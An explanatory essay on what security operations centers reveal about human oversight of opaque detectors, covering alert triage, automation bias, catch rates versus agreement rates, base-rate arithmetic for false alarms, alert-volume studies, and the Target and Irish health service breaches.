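# What security operations centers show about human oversight of opaque AI systems

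## What security analysts review, and how to tell review from a signature

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks for intrusions and decides which warnings need action. It may be part of the organization it defends or sell the service to clients. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) say in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that SOCs usually have two to ten staff, though the largest employ hundreds, and that most SOCs operate around the clock. The staff work daily with alerts, which are notices from software (the detector) that an event may be an attack.

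For about two decades, SOC analysts have judged detectors whose reasoning they often cannot see. Their work is one of the longer records of people supervising opaque machines. Lawmakers and AI developers now face the question of whether a person assigned by a law or a company to check an AI system catches its errors or only signs off on them. The SOC record can help answer this question only if we know what information analysts have to work with and have a measure that distinguishes careful review from merely signing off.

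### From sensor to closed ticket

An alert begins as entries in a log. Firewalls, routers, servers and laptops record the activity that passes through them. In one case from the European SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied, the logs held 2,034 events from four hours when one internal machine probed others. Detection software condensed these into 15 alerts for port scanning, which means trying a machine's numbered entry points to find out which services answer. Intruders scan ports to map a network they have just entered. Such alerts go to a security information and event management platform, or SIEM, which gathers logs and alerts from many sources and shows them to the analysts.

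A Tier 1 analyst is usually the first person to look at an alert. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the common division of labor. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by closing them as harmless, investigating them, or escalating those that exceed their skill or remit. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has reached, and can block traffic, disable an account, wait for more evidence or escalate again. Managers expect Tier 1 to work faster than Tier 2. Not every SOC has tiers, and in some each analyst handles a case from start to finish.

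For the port scan, the Tier 1 analyst had the source address, the destination, the number of attempts and the firewall's action. The asset database, which lists the organization's machines and their roles, showed that the scan was scheduled and came from a server running Nessus, a program companies use to search their own networks for weaknesses. An analyst who finds that entry closes the ticket in a minute. Without it, the same 15 alerts look like an intruder at work and should go to Tier 2. Moosmann and colleagues therefore rated the case trivial with context and relevant without it.

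The detector in this case correctly identified a scan, and only the alert's implication was wrong. Researchers disagree over whether to count such "benign triggers" as false positives, so a detector's error rate depends partly on the definition. Reviewing the queue also can't catch an attack that the detector classifies as harmless, because Tier 1 never receives an alert. Only someone who searches the raw logs, as threat hunters do in larger SOCs, has a chance of finding it.

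### Rules an analyst can read, and scores

A signature rule is a pattern that a person wrote, such as a specific string of bytes in a file, a known hostile address, or more than a set number of connection attempts in a minute. An analyst who doubts an alert can open the rule, compare it with the logged event and see which condition the event met. If the rule is bad, the analyst can discover that too.

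Learned detectors work from examples. An anomaly detector builds a statistical model of normal activity, such as when an account logs in and how much data it moves, and scores each new event by how far it departs from that model. Behavioral endpoint detection tracks what programs do on a laptop or server (which process started which, what files changed, where the machine connected) and evaluates the sequence using written rules, trained models or, often, both. A malware classifier is trained on many files that people have labeled malicious or harmless, and outputs the probability that a new file is malicious.

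A learned model often gives the analyst only a number or a label. This output may combine thousands of features, none of which is a reason by itself, and vendors tend to keep the features and their weights secret. The analyst cannot check the event against the condition it met, because there is no such condition, and has to either investigate the event from scratch or trust the score. Vendors also hide some of their rules, so opacity is not unique to machine learning, but a hidden rule has a text that someone could disclose.

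In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why anomaly detectors that did well in research papers were rarely used on working networks. Machine learning, they argued, is good at recognizing things that resemble what it has seen before, but anomaly detection requires finding new attacks with a model that has learned only what normal traffic looks like. Errors also do more harm than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may let an intruder in. Normal traffic varies far more than people expect, so unusual traffic is weak evidence of an attack. The detector reports a deviation, but the operator needs to know what it means under local policy, and a bank may forbid activity that a university permits. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the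 "semantic gap." Researchers also had little realistic data for testing detectors, and attackers would adapt to whatever the researchers built.

Part of Sommer and Paxson's account is out of date. Classifiers trained on labeled malware are now common in security products, and they do the kind of matching that Sommer and Paxson thought suited machine learning. The complaint about testing has held up better. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence in 87 core studies of AI tools that filter, rank or explain alerts. Only a small subset earned the top grade, which required evidence from production or the field. Analysts also still face the semantic gap whenever they receive a score without a reason.

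### Automation bias, disuse and rubber-stamping

Well before most SOCs existed, the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways people mishandle such advice in a 1997 review. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they attributed the false alarms to designers who set a threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. An example of disuse is an analyst muting a noisy detector and missing its one true warning.

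Automation bias is one cause of misuse. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, an analyst sees "malicious, 97%" and stops investigating. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that a related state, complacency, occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do during a SOC shift.

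Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's output without a check that could have led to rejection. It overlaps with automation bias, which is a tendency in the reviewer, but it can also happen without that bias. Even a reviewer who distrusts the machine entirely will rubber-stamp if they have only ten seconds per item, or if the form has no option to reject.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which the kind of mistake people made seemed to depend on when they saw the machine's verdict. Participants viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, roughly half of them with a camouflaged soldier. Some saw a detection program's verdict before they answered. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the program was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so misuse (relying on the program when it was wrong) outweighed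 disuse (ignoring it when it was right). In a related experiment, participants saw the verdict only after committing to an answer, and later chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or the program's. Of those who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured errors on individual pictures and the other measured a single choice about a reward. But it counts against hiding the verdict until the analyst has decided, because people who have already made up their minds may ignore a machine that is better than they are.

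### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. People who can only observe lack it, and so do people who have only "pseudo-options", such as an operator whose stop button does not work or a Tier 1 analyst whose escalations nobody reads.

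Epistemic access means knowing enough to make a decision: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. SOC staff complain about lacking it more than about anything else. In interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, about 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers said they lacked a full view of the networks they defended, and one manager had no complete inventory of devices. The port scan example shows how a missing inventory can affect a verdict.

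Self-control means the reviewer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A very reliable system can therefore reduce its reviewer's self-control.

The last condition is that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. Reviewers who fail this condition usually have conflicting incentives and are rarely malicious. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report after every override may accept an output they believe is wrong. A SOC that judges analysts by the number of tickets they close tempts them to do the same. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the four conditions and adds that satisfying, well-designed work may improve a reviewer's intentions, though no interface will stop someone with bad intentions.

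Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer who lacks any one of them is not effective and cannot fairly be blamed. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants seem to have felt something similar. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

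The definitions are deliberately vague, because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting and effectiveness comes in degrees. Used as a checklist, the four conditions can reveal a review that is bound to fail because the reviewer has no information or no authority, but they can't show that a review works, which requires counting the errors the reviewer stopped.

### Why agreement proves nothing

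The easiest figure for an organization to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the analyst's decision matches the machine's verdict. A high rate does not show that the machine is good or that the analysts are attentive, though managers may read it that way. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95 times, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees 100 times and misses the five errors.

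| Reviewer of 100 verdicts, 5 of them wrong | Agrees with the machine | Final decision is right | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100 | 95 | 0 of 5 |
| Makes no mistakes | 95 | 100 | 5 of 5 |
| Corrects four errors, overturns one right verdict | 95 | 98 | 4 of 5 |
| Overturns five right verdicts, corrects nothing | 95 | 90 | 0 of 5 |

Three of these reviewers have the same agreement rate, even though one of them does only harm. The catch rate, in the last column, separates reviewers who read the outputs from those who just sign off on them. It is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.

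Agreement and final accuracy depend on the share of the machine's verdicts that are right (r), the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer catches (c) and the share of right verdicts the reviewer overturns (s). If only two verdicts are possible, agreement equals r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − c), and final accuracy equals r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c. A higher catch rate therefore lowers agreement but raises accuracy. Review improves on the machine alone only when the reviewer corrects more verdicts than they wrongly overturn, which means (1 − r)c is greater than rs.

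The soldier experiment shows how hard that last inequality is to satisfy. If we treat the error figures of Dzindolet and colleagues as simple proportions, the catch rate is 73% and s, the share of right verdicts that reviewers spoil, is 13%. This is a rough reading, because they derived the figures from a signal-detection measure and pooled programs of different reliability. At these rates, review helps only if the program is right less than about 85% of the time. If the program is right 95% of the time, the same reviewers would lower accuracy to about 86%, because there are so many more right verdicts to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Judging glimpses of terrain differs from SOC triage, where the two kinds of mistake also have very different consequences. Sending a harmless event for investigation takes some working time, while closing a real attack can mean losing the network. Reports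 of a catch rate should therefore include the rate of spoiled verdicts, and give both rates separately for missed attacks and false alarms.

It also needs a comparison with people who never saw the machine's verdict. Suppose analysts who see the verdict correct one of the machine's five errors. If colleagues who judge the same five events without it get four right, the verdict has misled the first group, and automation bias is the likely explanation. If the colleagues also get only one right, the events were hard and the analysts lacked epistemic access, so warning them against over-trust won't help. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 in the soldier experiment is ambiguous in the same way on its own, since a program may fail on the same pictures that people find difficult.

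### Which evidence can supply a catch rate

Most research on SOC staff cannot measure how often analysts catch errors. Moosmann and colleagues searched the literature for studies of how practitioners triage alerts and explain their decisions, and found 55 papers that involved human participants. Of these, 34 used interviews, nine used questionnaires and seven used field exercises. Only 14 of the 55 made clear that all participants were SOC professionals. Interviews can reveal a missing inventory or a tool that everybody ignores, but analysts cannot report the errors they failed to notice, and calculating a catch rate requires counting those errors.

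Logs and tickets hold the machine's verdict, the analyst's decision and the time between them. A SOC can use these to compute how often the two agree, and to notice that someone closes alerts in four seconds, but not to tell whether a verdict was correct. Ndichu and colleagues, in their formal description of alert screening, give each alert one label for what it really was and another for what the analyst called it, and a ticket normally contains only the analyst's. If machine and analyst both pass an attack as harmless, the record shows agreement and a closed case. A SOC can look for such errors by investigating a random sample of closed alerts a second time, but the sample has to be large. If the system is right 95 times in 100, a sample of 200 contains about ten wrong verdicts, so a single one changes the share that analysts caught by ten percentage points. Real attacks are rare among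 alerts, so the sample may contain none, which is a reason to stage some.

Breach inquiries reconstruct one failure in detail, often including which alert fired, who saw it and what that person had the authority to do. They are the best source on which of the four conditions was missing. They can't show how often review fails, because attacks that analysts stop don't lead to inquiries. Detector benchmarks report rates, but only for the detector, since the tests include no human reviewer.

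In an experiment, the researcher knows the truth about every item, can include wrong verdicts on purpose, and can randomly assign some analysts to work without the machine, as researchers have done in a trial with phishing emails. But experiments don't reproduce ordinary working conditions. Participants know they are being watched, and they soon become suspicious if a test contains enough wrong verdicts to measure anything, which doesn't happen with a system that is right 95 times in 100.

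## Alert volume and the limits of human attention

The more alerts arrive, the less time an analyst can spend on each one. Because attacks are rare, the number of alerts depends mostly on how often the detector misjudges harmless events. Stefan Axelsson worked out the consequences of this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). They apply to any detector of rare events, including software that flags suspicious actions by AI agents.

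### Why most alerts are false alarms

The detection rate is the share of attack events that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that do. But an analyst looking at an alert needs to know the probability that it comes from a real attack. This can be calculated with Bayes' rule from those two rates and the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks.

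Write I for an event that is part of an intrusion and A for an alert. Attacks that trigger an alert make up P(I) × P(A | I) of all events, where the vertical bar means "given". Harmless events that trigger one make up P(not I) × P(A | not I). Every alert belongs to one of these two groups, so the share of alerts that are real is the first group divided by the sum of both:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

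Suppose an organization logs a million events a day, 20 of which are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other events. That produces 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of alerts are real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 170 analyst hours a day. That would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, more than twice the staff of a typical SOC.

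| False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Analyst hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,018 | 0.2% | 1,670 |
| 0.1% | 1,018 | 1.8% | 170 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.001% | 28 | 64% | 5 |

Catching all 20 attacks in the example would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 1.8% to 2%. The false-positive rate matters far more because it applies to about 50,000 times as many events as the detection rate does. Axelsson calculated that even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would leave a third of the alerts false.

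His own example had the same proportions, with a million log records a day and two intrusions that touched ten records each. He treated every ten records as one event. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this gives about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones. Grouping the records cuts the number of alerts to a tenth, but an alert is no more likely to be real than before.

The phrase "false alarm rate" has two meanings. Axelsson used it for the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts, uses it for the share of alerts that turn out to be false, and reports that this rate is often above 95% for intrusion detectors. The detector in the example has a rate of 0.1% in the first sense and 98% in the second, so a vendor and an analyst could honestly quote very different rates for the same product.

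The base rate also makes the absence of an alert look more reliable than it is. Only two of the 998,982 events that trigger no alert are attacks, so 99.9998% of them are benign. But with a detector that never raised an alert, 99.998% of the events without one would still be benign.

Axelsson expected that a security officer who received 100 alerts a day, two of them real, would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. This would be disuse. The rates that determine how many alerts are real don't establish how people will respond to them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* noted that researchers had still published few quantitative experiments on analysts.

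### Fourteen million alerts at a supercomputing center

Organizations rarely release their alerts, so most evidence about volume comes from interviews and surveys. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), is an exception. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which serves more than 17,000 users and has nine SOC staff. Zeek, a network monitoring program, raised the alerts between April 2018 and July 2022.

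Zeek raised about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, when the records resume after a gap. By then the SOC had refined its rules and added a router that could automatically block the source of an alert. The router handled 45% of the alerts in this second period. Yang and colleagues sorted alerts by cause only for the second period, which had 14.4 million.

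| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: an intruder got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt: an attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger: a correct alert about permitted activity | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The figure for true attacks comes from only three incidents. One produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and the other two produced the remaining 13. Without the largest incident, fewer than one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack. Some of the unknown alerts may belong to attacks that the SOC missed.

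Two SOC analysts helped the researchers identify the benign triggers by going through each category of alert, and they counted only clear cases. About 2.7 million came from outside companies that the center had hired to test its defenses. Another 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, which required no judgment about whether an attack was happening. Identifying other cases required knowledge that the SOC had never written down. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the automatic blocking.

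After that blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained. If all nine staff had spent eight hours every day reviewing only alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. At ten minutes per alert, they would have reached 3% of the queue. This is only a rough bound on their capacity, because an analyst can dismiss thousands of logging notices at once and a single investigation can cover many alerts. But the data also leave out alerts from endpoint tools and other sources.

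Even a conspicuous attack can continue for hours before anyone stops it, as the largest incident shows. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. Neither the break-in nor the earlier attempts triggered an alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning machines outside the center, and the alerts started. An ordinary machine on the network averaged 0.14 alerts in four hours, while this one caused 1,100. An analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert.

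The SOC operates around the clock, but fewer people work at night. In its incident reports going back to 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them. Most discoveries, though, came during working hours, peaking between eight and ten in the morning. Yang and colleagues concluded that human analysts were still the bottleneck. However, only about 90 reports included the hour, and the pattern might partly reflect which attacks are easy to notice by day.

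Analysts could not have caught every attack by paying more attention to the alert queue. Of the 11 successful attacks in the years with alert data, four triggered no relevant Zeek alert. The owners of the hijacked accounts noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. Three of the four involved stolen credentials, stolen meeting notes or a small number of phishing emails, which changed network traffic little.

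All of this comes from one unusual SOC. Researchers around the world need to reach the center's computers, so parts of its network are open to connections from anywhere. A bank with a strict firewall would probably see a different mix of alerts.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The supercomputing data quantified a complaint that Oxford researchers had heard from practitioners. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC workers and then interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their monitoring tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming.

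The title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. An incident responder explained that many alerts came from benign triggers. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will keep firing at a company that knowingly runs outdated Java. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were cases like this, in which the detector correctly found what it was looking for.

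Some alerts were mistakes. One customer sold a kind of folding table, and its orders contained the words "drop table," which is also a database command for deleting a table. Every sale triggered an alarm for a database attack. The SOC could not switch off the rule because it might also catch a real attack.

Nobody in the Oxford study counted the alerts with benign triggers, so the conclusion depends on what analysts remembered. The supercomputing data support it, at least for one network. Excluding true attacks and attempts, about two-thirds of the alerts there had a confirmed benign trigger. The distinction between bad rules and benign triggers matters because someone can rewrite a bad rule, but recognizing a benign trigger takes local knowledge, like the asset database entry in the port-scanning example.

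Employers and clients can also add to alert volume. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at his firm, which sold monitoring to other organizations, were mostly afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. This leaves the customer to reject the false alarms and removes one of the points at which a person could have stopped them.

The interviews by Kokulu and colleagues seem to contradict the Oxford findings. Fifteen of their 18 interviewees said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. The paper's introduction says that none of the interviewees considered false positives a major issue. *99% False Positives* was partly a response to this result.

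Managers' distance from the alert queue doesn't explain the disagreement, since two of the ten managers reported a high false-positive rate as a problem, compared with one of the eight analysts. The bigger difference is that the Oxford survey asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues reported whether people considered them a major issue. SOC staff can get a great many false positives and still worry more about machines they can't see. Even in the Oxford survey, six respondents agreed that current intrusion detectors were inadequate and seven disagreed.

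Definitions probably matter too. Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, but an analyst who closes an alert about an authorized scan may still think the tool worked correctly. The study did not separate benign triggers from mistakes, so we can't tell how many interviewees reasoned this way.

Tuning may be the explanation that matters most for human oversight. It means changing or suppressing rules so that known false alarms stop appearing. All the interviewees in the study by Kokulu and colleagues tuned their systems by hand, and one manager said his team had a good routine for it. Another manager said he could eliminate every false positive but would then miss some real attacks. Tuning spares analysts false alarms, but it can also keep real attacks from reaching them. It is also hard to reverse, because nobody receives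 an alert when a suppression hides an attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these suppressions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing better detection rules, presents one set of interviews as showing that SOCs lack coverage and miss new threats, and the other as showing that their rules are not specific enough and create needless work. The same SOC can have both problems, since broader rules increase the workload and narrower ones leave gaps. Both interview studies were small and recruited participants through contacts and referrals, so neither can show which problem is more common.

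The Oxford results also come mainly from people working with written rules. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, whereas by 2026, 79% of SOCs used AI tools of some kind, according to Elastic's summary of the *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026). Still, the Oxford interviewees already complained that when a commercial detector gave no reason for an alert, they had to research it themselves, which adds minutes to each item in a queue that is already too long.

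### The alerts that nobody examines

There seems to be no independent measurement of the share of alerts that go unexamined, but independent evidence shows that some SOCs can't examine them all. In the Oxford survey, the respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts would have had less than six seconds for each alert. One interviewee, describing a rule that fires constantly, said that "nobody's got the time to review all of them".

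Companies that sell security software publish estimates of how many alerts get attention. Prophet Security surveyed 250 security professionals and reported in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) that organizations left an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, with a median of 22%. Its earlier survey put the figure at about 40%, according to *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports that a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the vendor Crogl, found that organizations investigated only 37% of their alerts. Another vendor, Vectra AI, surveyed 1,450 people and found that 63% of alerts were "unaddressed", according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*.

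These vendor figures range from 28% to 63%, and each company has a commercial reason to publicize a large backlog. Respondents also had to estimate something that few SOCs record, and they may have disagreed about whether an alert counts as examined if software closed it or an analyst dismissed it in a batch. The surveys suggest that many SOCs leave a substantial share of alerts unexamined, but they don't establish a particular percentage.

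The harm from ignoring alerts is even less certain. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to the Prophet survey said an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. This figure counts organizations that remember at least one such case, so the probability that any given ignored alert is an attack could still be tiny.

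Which alerts a SOC skips may matter more than how many. Another vendor, Intezer, warns in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts labeled low-severity or informational. If that figure is right, a SOC that examined only the higher-severity alerts would still see the first sign of about 99% of confirmed incidents. Ranking alerts well could therefore let a SOC save a great deal of time while missing few attacks, though it would have to examine a sample of the skipped alerts to estimate how many it missed.

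Ten minutes per alert is a reasonable assumption for triage because most alerts don't need a thorough investigation, but it may also be too low. Prophet Security's respondents put the median time for a thorough investigation at about 45 minutes and the average at 75. At 45 minutes each, the 1,018 alerts in the worked example would take about 760 hours a day. Prophet Security sells faster investigations, however, so it benefits from long estimates.

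### When reviewing every alert lowers detection

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a model in which hiring enough analysts to examine everything reduces the number of attacks the system detects. The results come from a simulation with illustrative parameters, not field data.

In the model, three detectors together flag 98.4% of attack events and 14.3% of harmless ones. Call these rates P_D and P_F. Analysts review a randomly chosen share p of the alerts. They confirm 90% of the real attacks they see (d) and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false alarms (f). The system acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews, as if an analyst had confirmed it. This gives two formulas:

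Final detection = P_D × [p × d + (1 − p)]

False alarms reaching action = P_F × [p × f + (1 − p)]

When analysts review 12% of the alerts, final detection is 0.971 and the rate of false alarms that are acted on is 0.126. When they review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.007, but detection also falls, to 0.885. The analysts can reject an alert but can't add an attack that the detectors missed. The expression in brackets therefore never exceeds 1, and any reviewer who rejects some real attacks lowers detection. Among the alerts they review, these analysts have a catch rate of 95% for false alarms, and they wrongly reject 10% of the correct alerts. Their catch rate for missed attacks is zero.

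The model assumes that 2% of events are attacks. In 10,000 events, full review prevents action on about 1,330 false alarms but dismisses about 20 real attacks that the detectors had flagged. Full review is worthwhile if missing an attack does less harm than acting on about 68 false alarms. Blocking a legitimate connection for an hour may do very little harm, but shutting down a hospital system by mistake could be worse than some intrusions.

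Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their formulas do not support this. Both formulas are linear in p, so for any fixed costs the best choice is to review either everything or nothing, unless the two are equally good. An intermediate amount would be best only with something the simulation leaves out, such as analysts who become less accurate as their workload grows, or a queue that puts the most suspicious alerts first. The paper lists both as limitations. Both are realistic, so the conclusion may still be right.

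The result also depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews. If the system drops them instead of acting on them, the term (1 − p) disappears from both formulas. With the same detectors and analysts, more review then always improves detection:

| Share of alerts that analysts review | Detection if the system acts on the rest | Detection if the system drops the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.106 |
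| 25% | 0.959 | 0.221 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.885 |

SOCs use both automatic responses and human decisions. The supercomputing center's router acts automatically, but only on patterns that staff consider highly reliable. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt business, because they don't trust detectors that raise so many false alarms. In those SOCs, an alert doesn't stop an attack unless someone reads it and acts on it. At the retailer Target in 2013, staff received alerts but failed to act on them.

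## Three breaches in which the detector fired: Target, the Irish health service and 3CX

In 2013 Target's security software detected a program that criminals had installed to copy customers' card details out of the company's network. Target learned of the theft 12 days later, from the US Department of Justice. Detectors also gave correct warnings before ransomware shut down the Irish health service in 2021, and when attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company 3CX in 2023. In all three cases, people had time to investigate. The first alerts came about four days before any data left Target, six weeks before the ransomware ran in Ireland, and a week before security companies publicly confirmed the 3CX attack. Long alert queues can explain at most part of what went wrong.

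### Target, 2013

Much of the public record comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff wrote it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished its own forensic examination, and they hedged many of their findings.

Target had plenty of security tools, and in September 2013 it was certified as compliant with the card industry's security standards. On November 12, attackers got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used Target's network for billing and project management. By November 30 they had infected most of the checkout terminals with malware that copied card details from a terminal's memory. To get the details out, they needed a second program on one of Target's internal servers.

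Around November 28, Symantec antivirus software detected malicious behavior involving that server. On November 30 the attackers installed three variants of the second program, and FireEye, a malware detection system, raised an urgent alert. They updated the program just before midnight on December 2 and again just after midnight, and FireEye raised more alerts. The attackers began taking data out on December 2. If Target had cleaned the server after the first FireEye alert, they would have had to install the program again before taking any data.

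The alert that reached Target's staff had the generic name "malware.binary," which showed that FireEye had judged a file malicious but not what the file did. FireEye had reportedly also decoded the addresses of the outside servers that were to receive the data, so anyone who investigated could have found much more worrying evidence. But the attackers had disguised their program as a product of BMC Software, which makes tools for managing company computers, so a quick look at the file might have been reassuring.

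*Bloomberg Businessweek*, the Senate staff's source for this part of the story, reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore passed the November 30 alert to Target's security operations center in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, someone reviewed the evidence and misjudged it, rather than leaving the alert unread. The Senate staff also thought that employees might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Their report includes neither the ticket nor a count of similar alerts, so it doesn't show why the Minneapolis team didn't act. Either way, the Bangalore team did pass on the alert, so a security operations center that measured that team by the number of real attacks it escalated would have counted this one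 as a success.

FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The Senate staff did not explain why. A retailer has reason to be careful, because deleting a legitimate file from a server on the weekend after Thanksgiving could interrupt sales. Deleting the malware might only have delayed the attackers, since they still had access to the network and could have reinstalled it.

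Over the next two weeks the attackers moved 11 gigabytes of data to a server in Russia, sending it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. to blend in with the day's traffic. The Justice Department contacted Target on December 12, and Target removed most of the malware on December 15. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that the attackers had taken about 40 million card numbers and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

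### The Irish health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, had more than 70,000 computers and other devices but no SOC. About 15 full-time posts covered cybersecurity, two of them held by students, and nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock. These details come from *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consulting firm PwC. PwC reviewed more than 2,500 documents and other records and interviewed more than 190 people, but relied on another company's forensic work.

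The attack began on March 18, 2021, when an HSE employee opened a malicious spreadsheet that had arrived by email. Several warnings followed.

| Date | Detection or report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | HSE antivirus software detects the attack tools Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz on the employee's workstation | No investigation |
| May 7 | The software detects Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | None until the HSE's security provider writes on May 12 |
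| May 10 | "Hospital C" asks its own provider about Cobalt Strike alerts | The provider calls the risk low, and the hospital does not investigate |
| May 12 | The HSE's provider emails about alerts on two servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE's security team runs the scans the same day |
| May 12, late evening | "Hospital A" reports a break-in that seems to come from the HSE | The HSE decides the next day that the hospital is the source |
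| May 13 | The HSE's provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since May 7 | The security team asks colleagues to restart servers |
| May 14, about 1 a.m. | The attackers run the ransomware | The HSE shuts down all its systems |

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks, and ransomware groups often use it to control computers they have broken into. Mimikatz extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. The antivirus software recorded both on March 31 but did not stop them, because the HSE had set it to monitor only.

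The HSE's provider warned the security team twice before the ransomware ran. The team acted promptly both times, and on May 12 it did what the provider had asked. But it never established how an attack tool had got onto the servers or who was controlling it, which a manager looking only at response times would have missed. A scan looks for malicious files, but these attackers were already using administrators' accounts. A restart clears a computer's memory, but in March the attackers had set up the first workstation so that their access would survive a restart, and on May 7 they had installed more malware there for the same purpose.

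The HSE also had a contract for emergency help with critical incidents but did not use it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the team had causal power but lacked epistemic access. PwC concluded that the staff did not have the expertise to understand the alerts and that the HSE had no procedure to guide them.

Hospital A's report gave the HSE a separate reason to suspect its own network. The hospital asked about two network addresses, and the HSE found that both belonged to its own servers. Staff then concluded in an email that the HSE was "under threat from Hospital A, not the other way around". They did not connect the hospital's report with the antivirus alerts.

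Hospital C made a different mistake. It asked a sensible question and was told that its antivirus software had already dealt with the threat. According to PwC's timeline, the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. The ransomware later ran on the hospital's systems.

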